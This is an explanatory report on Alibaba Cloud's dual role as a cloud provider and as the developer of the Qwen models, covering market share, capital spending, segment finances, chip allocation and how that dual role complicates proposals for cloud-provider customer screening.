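# Alibaba Cloud as Host and Developer of the Qwen Models

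## What Alibaba Cloud, Qwen and cloud customer screening are

Alibaba Cloud is the cloud computing business of Alibaba Group, the Chinese company best known for its online marketplaces Taobao and Tmall. It rents out computing capacity in data centers in China and abroad. The group also develops Qwen, one of the leading families of Chinese AI models, and trains these models on its own capacity, so it is both a provider of computing power and one of its largest users. Having both roles complicates provider-side screening, an AI governance proposal under which cloud companies would check who rents their machines and for what purpose, and would report or refuse some customers.

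### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train or run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic these models use. Examples include Nvidia's H200 and Alibaba's own Zhenwu series. A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers link thousands of them into a cluster, over a network fast enough for them all to work on one job.

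Training builds a model by processing huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months for a large model. Inference is running the finished model for users, and each question is a separate, small job. The same chips can often do both, so a list of the hardware a customer rents is not enough to tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one.

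Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS, common in chip specifications, means operations per second.) Researchers estimate a run's size by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days at full speed. Real runs fall well short of full speed because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% of full speed, the same cluster would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

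### What Alibaba Cloud sells, and how large it is

Alibaba Cloud's basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent servers, storage and networks over the internet and run their own software on them. A company can rent a cluster of AI chips this way to train a model. Alibaba Cloud also sells platform services, or ready-made tools for building software, and "model as a service", where customers pay for the output of a model that Alibaba runs instead of renting machines. According to btw.media's *Alibaba's cloud toll is the fixed cost behind China's AI commerce stack*, the group includes all three in its annual report and claims that about 67% of the companies listed on mainland China's stock exchanges were customers in the last fiscal year.

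How much Alibaba can see depends on the product. An IaaS customer brings its own code and data, and Alibaba mainly sees how many machines are running and for how long. With model as a service, every request passes through Alibaba's software.

The cloud segment had revenue of nearly 61 billion yuan (about $9 billion) in the quarter from July to September 2026, up 53% on the year before, according to Chan (2026) in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, an Associated Press report. That was a little over a fifth of the group's total revenue. Sales to outside customers grew faster, by 64%, according to 陈 (2026) in *阿里最新财报*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Alibaba attributed the demand to AI laboratories and to customers in fields such as internet services, cars, robotics and finance. AI-related products were still a minority of the business in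 the previous quarter, when Alibaba (2026) put their revenue at $1.8 billion, about a quarter of the segment's $7.1 billion. Alibaba has also been building heavily, and in 2025 it pledged to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

Alibaba Cloud is China's largest cloud provider according to estimates by market research firms, which do not all measure the same thing. Alibaba's *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results and Interim Results* cites an estimate from the firm Omdia that Alibaba Cloud held 35.8% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025. For the full year, Omdia put its share at 38.1% of a market worth 56.7 billion yuan, according to an Alibaba Cloud notice that the portal Sina republished (新浪网, *中国AI云市场阿里云占比38.1%稳居第一！*, 2026). Omdia divides this market into rented AI infrastructure and model services, and Alibaba Cloud ranked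 first in both.

Another firm, Frost & Sullivan, put Alibaba Cloud's share of China's "full-stack AI cloud" market at 42% in the first half of 2026, as 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026) reported on October 28. This was more than twice the share of the runner-up, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, and more than the next three providers' shares combined. The 42% is not directly comparable with the 38.1% figure because Frost & Sullivan includes platform services in its market, as IT168's *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告* (2026) explains. On that definition, Alibaba Cloud already had 40.1% in 2025, so its share rose by about two percentage points. The market was growing very fast, with revenue in the first half of 2026 nearly matching that of all of 2025.

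Alibaba Cloud has a similar lead in cloud services overall, including those that don't involve AI. Omdia gave it 36% of mainland China's cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2025, against 16% for Huawei and 9% for Tencent. The research firm Gartner, counting only IaaS, put its share in China at 32.8% for 2025, according to China Innovation Watch's *Alibaba Cloud’s China IaaS share hits 32.8% on AI demand* (2026). Its worldwide share was 7.7%, in fourth place and far behind Amazon, Microsoft and Google. TechNode Global reported from the same Gartner study that it was the largest provider in Asia and the Pacific, with 22.5%.

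Alibaba Cloud can fairly be called China's largest cloud on any of these measures, with a share between a third and two fifths. These are shares of revenue or spending, so they do not show how many AI chips Alibaba operates or how many of those its own laboratories use.

### The Qwen models

Alibaba began research on large AI models in 2019, according to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026). It presented the first Qwen model in April 2023 under the Chinese name Tongyi Qianwen, and that August it published the weights of a small version with 7 billion parameters. Weights are, for practical purposes, a model's parameters. A model whose weights are published is called "open-weight", and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it. A closed model stays on servers the developer chooses, and users can reach it only through an app or an API, a paid connection for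 programmers.

Qwen now includes language, image and audio models in many sizes. Its open-weight releases have made it popular with developers outside China as well. By August 2026, Alibaba counted more than 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivative models, which are versions other people made from a Qwen model. Ten months earlier, it had counted 180,000 derivatives. The number of derivatives is perhaps a better measure of use than downloads, since automated systems may download the same model many times.

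The largest Qwen models, labeled Max, have mostly stayed closed. The exception is Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model with public weights, according to PyTorchKR's Korean developer forum post *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) describes the model's release on August 3, 2026.

Its successor, Qwen4-Max, is the current flagship. Some sources date it to September 2026 and others to November, because Alibaba made three announcements. On September 22, at its annual Apsara conference, Alibaba (2026) said only that Qwen 4 was in training. On November 11, it opened a preview to developers with a subscription and to users of several Alibaba apps, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). It launched the model on November 16,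 making it generally available through QwenCloud, its service for developers, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, as many as its predecessor. It is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of input. According to PyTorchKR, that part has 71 billion parameters. On the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, Qwen4-Max came first on four, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the others. It is therefore near the frontier but does not lead overall.

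Qwen4-Max's weights are closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max is the only earlier Max model with open weights, so Alibaba has in effect returned to its older practice. It still plans to release the weights of smaller Qwen4 models. Keeping the weights closed lets Alibaba shut a user out of Qwen4-Max. It cannot do this with Qwen3.8-Max, because anyone with enough chips can run that model on another company's cloud or in a private data center.

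### Screening by the cloud provider

Provider-side screening is modeled on banking law, which requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Several groups of AI governance researchers have proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. Their proposals differ in detail, but the basic procedure has five steps.

1. The provider identifies the customer and its owners. A company name is not enough, because a firm that may not rent the chips itself could act through a subsidiary abroad, or could divide one large job among several accounts that look unrelated.
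2. The provider asks what the compute is for. Climate simulation, film rendering and AI training can all call for big clusters. An answer proves little on its own, but it gives the provider something to compare with what the customer later does.
3. The provider watches for very large training jobs. It does not have to read the customer's code or data for this. Billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, which puts a ceiling on the number of FLOP. The pattern of use helps as well: thousands of chips working in step for weeks look like training, while a load that rises and falls with the hours of the day looks more like inference.
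4. The provider reports jobs above a threshold to a public authority. With a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example would cross the line in under 12 days at full speed, or in about 29 days at 40% of it.
5. The provider refuses the customer or cuts it off. Grounds might include a false identity, a use that does not match the stated purpose, or an order from the authority.

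The first two steps, known as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, need little more than paperwork. Monitoring requires technical judgment, and reporting requires a public body that can interpret what it receives.

Researchers favor the cloud as a checkpoint partly because there are few large providers. According to Omdia, three companies accounted for 61% of mainland China's cloud infrastructure market in late 2025. An authority that wanted to learn about large training runs could begin with a handful of firms instead of having to find every developer with a big project.

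Large clusters are also hard to hide, whereas a developer can copy data and algorithms in secret at almost no cost. Ten thousand AI chips fill a sizable hall and draw roughly as much electricity as ten thousand homes. Their operator also has to know what the chips are doing to keep them running and bill customers.

A cloud company can cut off a customer's rented compute within minutes by closing the account, even halfway through a training run. A chip manufacturer has little control over a chip after shipping it. Governments have noticed that renting chips matters as much as owning them. Some Chinese companies had been using foreign data centers to train models on chips they could not legally import, and in November 2026 the United States restricted such remote access, as Chan reported.

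Customer screening assumes that the provider and the customer are separate parties with separate interests, so that one can question the other and turn it away. When Alibaba trains Qwen on its own cloud, they are parts of the same company. In the spring of 2026 Alibaba combined its cloud business with its chip design unit, T-Head, in one segment and grouped its AI model laboratories separately, but both sides have the same chief executive and board. Questions about the customer's identity and purpose would tell Alibaba nothing new. Monitoring would still produce a record of chips and hours, but the people reading it would work for the company doing the training. Alibaba would be reporting on itself to the authorities, and to refuse the customer, it would have to halt work on a model that its own cloud business sells.

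## What Alibaba has pledged and spent on data centers

In 2020 Alibaba pledged to invest 200 billion yuan in cloud infrastructure over three years. In 2025 it pledged at least 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure over the following three years, and in September 2026 it added a goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. Alibaba looks likely to meet the 2025 pledge. It spent about 264 billion yuan from the start of 2025 to the end of September 2026, and at its recent pace it would pass 380 billion in the spring of 2027, almost a year early. The 20-gigawatt goal is in doubt because Alibaba warned in November 2026 that it might have to lower it.

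### The pledges

It is unclear whether Alibaba kept its April 2020 pledge to spend 200 billion yuan over three years. When Alibaba (2025) announced its next pledge, of 380 billion yuan, it said this was more than all its AI and cloud spending of the past decade. If Alibaba did spend the 200 billion yuan in those three years, it spent less than 180 billion in the other seven years of that decade. This is possible, since the cloud business was much smaller in the 2010s, but the 2025 statement sets only an upper limit on spending and does not confirm that Alibaba kept the earlier pledge.

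Alibaba made the second pledge on February 24, 2025, announcing a plan to invest at least 380 billion yuan, then worth $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. The announcement gave no exact start date and did not divide the money between chips and buildings, or between capacity for customers and capacity for Alibaba's own models. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, gave reasons that fit both kinds of capacity. He named artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do people's intellectual and physical work, as the company's main long-term objective, and called cloud computing its clearest source of revenue from AI.

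On the results call of November 2025, nine months after the pledge, executives told investors that spending might exceed the minimum of 380 billion yuan, depending on supply and demand, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. (Alibaba's second quarter of fiscal 2026 ran from July to September 2025.) They also said that investment was still not keeping up with demand and that they expected AI capacity to stay scarce for two or three years, according to StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript with a summary. Alibaba did not replace the 380 billion with a higher number. In the opening shareholder letter of Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), Wu and the chairman, Joe Tsai, again wrote of scaling up investment in AI infrastructure and chips without naming a sum.

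Alibaba's goal of September 22, 2026 concerns capacity instead of money. The company wants the data centers that its cloud business operates worldwide to exceed 20 gigawatts by 2032, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*. Cloud companies measure data centers in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips they can run. If one AI chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 20 gigawatts could run 10 to 13 million chips. The real number would be lower, since Alibaba's data centers also contain many ordinary servers.

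The goal can't easily be converted into yuan, because the cost of a gigawatt depends heavily on which chips fill the building, and a cloud company can also operate a data center that it leases from someone else. Alibaba's existing network had 92 availability zones in 29 regions at the end of 2025, according to its *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026). An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections, so that a failure in one zone does not bring down another.

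### What Alibaba has spent

Capital expenditure is the best measure of results. It is the money a company spends on lasting assets, which at Alibaba are mainly servers, chips and data centers. The table compares this spending with operating cash flow, the cash from day-to-day business after running costs. Free cash flow is roughly what remains of that cash after capital expenditure.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow (billion yuan) | Free cash flow (billion yuan) | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Running total from January 2025 (billion yuan) |
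|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 27.5 | 3.7 | about 23.8 | 23.8 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.7 | −18.8 | 38.7 | 62.5 |
| July–September 2025 | 10.1 | −21.8 | about 31.5 | 94.0 |
| October–December 2025 | 36.0 | 11.3 | about 24.7 | 118.7 |
| January–March 2026 | 9.4 | −17.3 | about 26.7 | 145.4 |
| April–June 2026 | 22.9 | −44.7 | 67.7 | 213.1 |
| July–September 2026 | 15.7 | −34.5 | 50.5 | 263.6 |

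The figures for both April–June quarters come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), and the latest one from 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. (Some reports, including this one, give a figure for April–June 2026 that rounds to 67.8 billion yuan. Alibaba's own figure is 67,678 million.)

The word "about" marks an estimate. The estimate for July–September 2025 is calculated from the 60% growth that Alibaba reported a year later. The estimates for the other three quarters are operating cash flow minus free cash flow. This method is inexact because Alibaba makes some small adjustments when it calculates free cash flow. In the three quarters that do have exact figures, it is off by about 2% at most.

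By this count, Alibaba had spent 69% of the 380 billion yuan 19 months after making the pledge. If the three years instead began with the financial year in April 2025, the total is about 240 billion yuan, or 63%, at exactly the halfway point. On either count, Alibaba needs to spend only about 23 billion yuan a quarter to reach 380 billion in time, no more than its lowest quarterly spending in the table.

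Spending has varied widely from quarter to quarter. Alibaba spent about 24.7 billion yuan in October–December 2025, down from about 31.9 billion a year earlier, in the same quarter that executives told investors they might exceed the 380 billion yuan pledge. In April–June 2026, it spent more than in the previous two quarters combined. Spending in that period equaled one-fourth of the group's revenue and was well above the cloud business's revenue.

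Alibaba gave several reasons for the jump. One was the timing of its purchases, since a few big orders can sharply raise one quarter's spending. It was also buying more CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, because it expected customers to use more AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Many chip components had become more expensive too, so part of the increase in the table reflects higher prices rather than added capacity.

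The table covers the whole group, including its shopping and delivery businesses, whereas the pledge covers only cloud and AI, but the difference seems small. In November 2025, Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, said capital expenditure on AI and cloud infrastructure was about 120 billion yuan over the past four quarters. The whole group's capital expenditure in those quarters was about 126 billion, which would put the AI and cloud share at roughly 95%. If that share has held since, about 250 billion of the 264 billion yuan counts toward the pledge.

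Xu's 120 billion is a poor measure of progress on the pledge because it covers four quarters that began in October 2024, months before Alibaba announced the 380 billion. About a quarter of the group's spending in that period came in 2024.

### How Alibaba pays for it

From January 2025 to September 2026, Alibaba's operating cash flow was about 142 billion yuan, a little over half of its capital expenditure. The remaining 122 billion or so had to come from reserves, asset sales, borrowing or new shares.

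At first, this gap came mainly from a fall in operating cash flow, not from AI. Alibaba's free cash flow went from an inflow of 73.9 billion yuan to an outflow of 46.6 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2026, according to the company. Capital expenditure rose by about 33 billion, which explains just over a quarter of the roughly 120 billion change. The fall in operating cash flow accounts for the other 87 billion. Alibaba named its heavy spending on quick commerce, the delivery of meals and groceries within about half an hour, as a main reason for the decline.

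AI infrastructure became the main cause of the decline in free cash flow in the spring of 2026. Operating cash flow was 11% higher than a year earlier in April–June and 55% higher in July–September, but free cash flow worsened in both quarters because capital expenditure grew by more. Smaller losses on quick commerce limited the decline in July–September, 陈 reported, as did advance payments from cloud customers. These payments provide a modest amount of financing, since Alibaba receives the money before it has to provide the service.

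Alibaba can draw on large reserves. Before subtracting debt, it held 573.9 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments in September 2025, and 474.5 billion the following June. In August 2026 it sold new shares worth HK$80 billion (about $10 billion, or nearly 70 billion yuan). It promised to put all the proceeds into AI, with a focus on infrastructure, according to 饶. The proceeds would cover about four months of capital expenditure at the latest quarter's rate.

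The share sale lifted the reserves to 487.9 billion yuan at the end of September, according to 凤凰网财经 (2026), in *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来*, an article from the finance desk of the Chinese portal ifeng. Without the sale, the reserves would have fallen to about 420 billion. The sale diluted existing shareholders' stakes, and the average number of shares was 3.1% higher than a year before. A second sale of the same size would dilute them more, because Alibaba's US-listed shares fell to their lowest price of the year after the November results and the company would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount.

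Alibaba's profit is a poor guide to what it can afford, because it includes increases in the value of shares that Alibaba holds in other companies, which bring in no cash until it sells the shares. In July–September 2026, its net income of 64.4 billion yuan was more than its capital expenditure, but the quarter included 73.3 billion yuan of interest and investment gains, mostly from such increases.

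At the latest quarter's rate of outflow, the reserves would last about three and a half years, longer than Alibaba expects to need them, since Wu has forecast positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. Xu promised to invest prudently and restore positive free cash flow as early as possible, according to 信報財經新聞's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. Alibaba can probably afford the spending, but with less room than its reserves suggest, because the years of heaviest spending are still to come.

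### The warning of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, three days after the United States published new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, Wu told investors that major changes in computing power policies around the world would affect Alibaba's data center plans both in China and abroad. Based on a first assessment, the company might lower its long-term capacity goal and overall investment plan, 饶 reported. Wu said capital expenditure might fall "to some extent" (translated from TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*). Alibaba was still assessing the effects, according to Chan.

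A cut would probably fall mainly on later years. Wu still expected investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, as T-Head increases its supply of chips. If he is right, the warning poses little threat to the 380 billion yuan pledge, whose three years end in early 2028. Alibaba also plans to invest more actively in Chinese computing power and its suppliers, according to TMTPost. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), Wu said that this capacity was developing faster than expected and would make up a growing share of Alibaba's total. Some of the money that Alibaba might have spent on data centers abroad may therefore go into Chinese chips.

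Wu expects cloud growth to slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45% in 2027, then return to 50% or more in 2028. Yet Alibaba kept its target of more than $100 billion in annual cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, with a 20% profit margin. If it builds less than planned, it can reach that target only by earning more from each unit of capacity, for example through higher prices or more efficient chips.

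The Japanese securities firm Mizuho thought this plausible. According to 凤凰网财经, it said the new rules were a delay that did not change the case for investing in Alibaba, and that scarce computing power could support prices and profit margins in the cloud business. Mizuho was considering Alibaba's value to shareholders, however. A delay in new capacity still hurts model training, even if Alibaba can charge customers more for the capacity it has.

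Wu has also argued that AI infrastructure can pay for itself within three years, and that growth depends on spending first. It is too early to test this, because almost half of Alibaba's capital expenditure since January 2025 came between April and September 2026, and much of the equipment bought then has had little time to generate revenue. Slower growth in 2027 would make the three-year estimate harder to meet, unless prices rise enough to compensate.

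Other Chinese companies face the same limits, including Tencent, a large cloud provider that also develops its own models. Its president, Martin Lau, said the US rule "sets everyone back in China", Chan reported. Lau expected it to affect the training schedule of Tencent's next models. Alibaba and Tencent both expect to rely more on Chinese chips in the long run.

### How much of the money goes to Qwen

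Outsiders cannot work out from these figures what Alibaba spends on training Qwen. Alibaba records a chip as capital expenditure when it buys it, regardless of how it later uses it. It may use the same chip to train a Qwen model for two months and then to handle customers' requests for years. To divide the chip's cost between the two, an outsider would need to know how many hours it was used for each. When Alibaba explained its record spending in April–June 2026, it mentioned customer demand and AI agents but not the training of its own models. Training could still have been a substantial part of that spending, because Alibaba's own laboratories can also use capacity bought for customers.

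Alibaba reports its AI laboratories together with its AI applications, so their accounts do not settle the matter either. The combined segment had an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan in July–September 2026, compared with 3.4 billion a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the larger loss to more investment in AI and to the cost of inference for the Qwen app, according to 饶. Training is therefore only one of the costs behind the loss, and revenue from the applications offsets some of those costs.

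Capital expenditure can also leave out computing power that Alibaba uses but does not own. If it rents chips from another company, the rent is an operating cost and does not appear in the table. To find out how much compute went into a particular Qwen model, an authority would have to ask Alibaba for its internal records of which machines ran the job and for how long.

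## How Alibaba divides computing capacity between Qwen and outside customers

Alibaba does not publish a breakdown of who uses its machines, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. In July–September 2026, about 22% of the cloud business's revenue came from other parts of Alibaba Group and about 78% from outside customers. The 22% covers the shopping sites and many other businesses as well as Qwen, so it does not measure Qwen's share. It may also leave out some of the compute that the Qwen laboratory uses, because the laboratory's costs have risen much faster than the cloud's internal sales. Wu said in November 2026 that Alibaba's own models and a few close partners would get the best new chips first.

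### Where the Qwen laboratory sits in the group

Qwen began in the cloud division, which Alibaba called the Cloud Intelligence Group until 2026. But by the time Alibaba reorganized its AI businesses that year, it was reporting the model laboratories under "All others", with a supermarket chain, a map service and a film business, rather than in the cloud segment. The category's revenue was 67.3 billion yuan in October–December 2025, mostly from goods sales and logistics, so outsiders could not see what the laboratories cost.

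Alibaba reorganized in two steps. By May 2026, it had set up the Alibaba Token Hub Business Group, which combined its AI models, model services and applications. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) Chips and cloud computing stayed outside this group. Alibaba reasoned that progress in AI now depends on developing models and applications together and learning from how customers use them.

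The second step changed Alibaba's reporting segments. During April–June 2026, the company combined the Cloud Intelligence Group with T-Head to form AI Cloud and Compute Services, the segment that hosts Qwen. The model laboratories became part of AI Labs and Applications, the segment that develops Qwen and also includes the Qwen consumer app and QwenWork, an AI agent for office work. Alibaba first published results for the new segments on August 20, 2026.

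Alibaba did not name a head for either segment in that announcement, and both report to Wu. It said the new segments reflect how its "chief operating decision maker" reviews the business, an accounting term for the person or committee that allocates resources among a company's segments. Disputes over chips between the laboratories and the cloud's sales staff are therefore settled by someone who ranks above both.

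The boundary between the segments is unclear. According to the annual report, model as a service belonged to the Token Hub group, but the report also lists it among the Cloud Intelligence Group's products. Alibaba did not include it in its list of the parts of AI Labs and Applications, so the revenue probably goes to the cloud segment. If so, the cloud segment receives much of the income from Qwen models that the laboratories pay to develop.

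T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, may not stay in the cloud segment in its present form. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, reported on November 11, 2026 that Alibaba was preparing to list T-Head separately, according to DoNews' *AI 云半年进账 1094 亿之后*. Alibaba had not announced such a plan. DoNews expects a listing to turn internal cooperation between T-Head and the cloud business into ordinary market transactions and make the cloud's costs easier to see.

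### What the two segments earn

The table shows each segment's revenue and adjusted EBITA, Alibaba's measure of segment profit. Adjusted EBITA is profit before interest, taxes and amortization, and it leaves out some other items, such as employees' share awards.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue (billion yuan) | Cloud adjusted profit (billion yuan) | AI labs and apps revenue (billion yuan) | AI labs and apps adjusted loss (billion yuan) |
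|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 33.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| July–September 2025 | 39.8 | about 4.0 | about 2.9 | 3.4 |
| April–June 2026 | 48.4 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 13.9 |
| July–September 2026 | 61.0 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

The figures for the latest quarter come from 饶. The two marked "about" are calculated from the growth rates that Alibaba reported a year later.

In July–September 2026, the laboratories and applications segment lost 1.7 billion yuan more than the cloud segment earned, compared with 8.2 billion yuan more in the previous quarter.

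How the loss is split between the cloud and the laboratories depends partly on the prices Alibaba charges itself. If the cloud gave the laboratories a discount on compute, its profit would fall and their loss would shrink by the same amount, and the group's result would not change. The cloud's rising profit therefore does not prove that hosting Qwen pays for itself.

### How much cloud revenue comes from inside Alibaba

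Alibaba's accounts put an upper limit on the cloud segment's sales to the rest of the group. When one segment sells to another, Alibaba subtracts the sale from the group's total revenue, since no money has come in from outside. These subtractions, listed as "inter-segment elimination", came to 18.3 billion yuan in April–June 2026, equal to 38% of the cloud segment's revenue that quarter. They cover sales among all segments, including logistics services for the shopping sites.

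Growth rates give a better estimate. The cloud's growth of 53% in July–September 2026 combined 64% from outside customers with 23% from internal ones, DoNews reported. Only one mix of the two can produce 53% overall. If *x* is the internal share of revenue a year earlier, then:

0.23*x* + 0.64(1 − *x*) = 0.53

This gives an *x* of about 27%. Internal revenue then grew more slowly than the total, so its share fell to 27% × 1.23 ÷ 1.53, or about 22%. That is about 13 billion yuan from inside Alibaba and 48 billion from outside. Because Alibaba rounds its growth rates, the true internal share could be from about 20% to 24%.

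The internal share was rising until recently. In July–September 2025, the cloud's total revenue grew by 34% but its outside revenue by only 29%, according to a transcript of the results call (MarketBeat, 2025). Combined with the estimate above, those rates imply that internal sales grew by roughly half in a year. In October–December 2025, Alibaba reported total growth of 36% and outside growth of 35%, so internal sales were still growing slightly faster. In April–June 2026, both rates were 45%. Outside sales then grew much faster than internal sales, and they accounted for almost nine-tenths of the cloud's growth over the year to September 2026.

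Internal sales still grew by 23%, so Alibaba did not necessarily take machines away from its own businesses. Revenue also depends on prices, and Alibaba may have raised prices for outside customers without charging its own units more.

Alibaba counts a customer as outside unless it is a consolidated subsidiary, which in practice means a company that Alibaba controls. Alibaba owns a large stake in Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, and records a share of its profit, but Ant is not a consolidated subsidiary. Any cloud services that Ant buys therefore count as outside sales.

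Outside revenue also includes "compute equipment solutions", which have little to do with capacity in Alibaba's data centers. Alibaba leaves them out when it reports recurring revenue from outside customers, which comes from pay-as-you-go cloud services, subscriptions and software renewals. Recurring revenue grew by 67%, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*, and equipment solutions grew by 55%, according to DoNews. If outside revenue consists only of these two parts, the same method as before puts equipment at very roughly a quarter of it. If Alibaba's own units buy no equipment, excluding it would raise the internal share of cloud revenue from 22% to about 26%.

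### Why Qwen's share is still unknown

Internal customers include Taobao and Tmall, which need servers for product searches, recommendations and orders. Alibaba's overseas shopping sites, map service and video business are also internal customers. All these businesses used a lot of computing power long before Qwen existed. Alibaba does not say how much of the roughly 13 billion yuan comes from these businesses and how much from its AI laboratories.

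The laboratories' costs put another upper limit on their training spending. Their segment's revenue plus its loss gives total costs of about 14.9 billion yuan in July–September 2026, and training is only part of that.

These costs are hard to reconcile with the cloud's internal sales. The segment's costs rose by more than 8 billion yuan over the year, and the reasons Alibaba gave, AI investment and inference, both involve a lot of compute. Yet the cloud's sales to all internal customers rose by only about 2.5 billion yuan. Unless the shopping sites and other internal customers cut their purchases sharply, the cloud cannot have recorded most of the laboratories' extra spending as sales.

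Several explanations are possible. The extra money may have gone mainly to staff and advertising, or the laboratories may have rented machines from other companies. Alibaba may also assign some servers directly to the laboratories and charge them for the cost without recording a sale. The group's accounts for April–June 2026 partly fit this last explanation. Product development expenses rose from 15.0 to 22.5 billion yuan, and Alibaba attributed the increase mainly to technology infrastructure and research staff. If Alibaba does assign servers this way, the 22% understates the share of its computing capacity that the group uses itself.

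Revenue is a poor measure of AI chip use, because Alibaba Cloud mostly sells ordinary servers, storage and databases. AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in July–September 2026, or 29% of the segment's revenue. AI's share of sales to outside customers is probably higher. In their May 2026 letter to shareholders, Tsai and Wu described AI products as 30% of the cloud's external revenue, which suggests that Alibaba excludes its own units from the AI figure. On that basis, AI made up about 37% of outside sales by September.

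Running Qwen for customers further complicates the division. When an outside company pays to use Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's chips run an Alibaba model, but the income counts as outside revenue. The carmakers BYD and NIO use Qwen in their cars, according to DoNews, and Apple planned to offer it to iPhone users in China in December 2026. The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth* reported that Wu has described good models as a way to sell the cloud's other products. A chip that trains Qwen is unavailable to customers for a few months, but the finished model may bring the cloud more business later.

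### Who gets the scarce chips

The shortage of AI capacity that executives described in 2025 continued into 2026. In remarks on the January–March 2026 results, published by Alibaba Cloud, Wu spoke of "an environment of compute scarcity". He saw this as an advantage for Alibaba, which makes its own chips and can charge well for them. The scarcity also constrains the Qwen laboratory, because Alibaba could rent out almost any chip the laboratory uses.

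The clearest figures on how Alibaba has divided its AI chips cover only those from its T-Head unit, not those from Nvidia and other suppliers. T-Head had shipped 470,000 chips by February 2026, and more than 60% of those in use served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to The National CIO Review. If nearly all of the chips were in use, Alibaba's own businesses had at most about 190,000. The internal share of T-Head chips, at just under 40%, may have been well above the internal share of cloud revenue. The figures do not separate training from inference.

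More than 400 outside companies were using T-Head chips early in 2026, and Alibaba counted more than 650 in August, in fields such as autonomous driving and finance. These counts don't measure how many chips each customer uses, and one AI laboratory training a large model could use more chips than hundreds of small firms.

According to Yicai Global, Wu told investors on November 19, 2026, that he expected T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. He said T-Head's flagship products would go first to developing Alibaba's own models and to "key deep cooperation partners". For inference, Alibaba would buy a wider mix of chips, including some from other Chinese manufacturers.

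This policy helps Qwen most in training, which needs many fast, matching chips at once. Alibaba can spread inference over older or mixed hardware, so an ordinary customer running a finished model may hardly notice the policy. An outside laboratory that wants to train a large model would have to become one of the close partners, wait, or accept other chips.

Wu did not name the partners or say how many chips they would receive. His statement is about future supply, so it does not contradict February's figure of more than 60% for outside customers. Alibaba could give Qwen first choice of the new chips and still rent out most of its total capacity.

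Alibaba also has strong reasons to serve its outside customers. Its target of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue by 2030 counts only outside sales, so using compute to train Qwen does not directly contribute to that target. It also owes services to customers who have paid in advance. Outside sales could not have grown by 64% in a year if Alibaba had kept most of its new capacity for itself. Qwen probably gets priority for its largest training runs, while customers use much of the remaining capacity.

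### Rival developers on Alibaba's cloud

Other AI laboratories are among Alibaba Cloud's important customers. Alibaba listed training and inference by AI laboratories first among the reasons for the cloud's latest growth, 陈 reported, but it did not say whether this included its own laboratories. Most of the laboratories were probably outside companies, since nearly all of the cloud's growth came from outside Alibaba.

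Alibaba did not name these laboratories. Public evidence indicates that models from two Chinese rivals, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have run on its machines. According to DoNews, Moonshot's very large Kimi K3 model has run on groups of T-Head's M890 chips that Alibaba opened to customers in the northern Chinese cities of Ulanqab and Zhongwei. Alibaba Cloud also made DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models available to its customers in early 2025.

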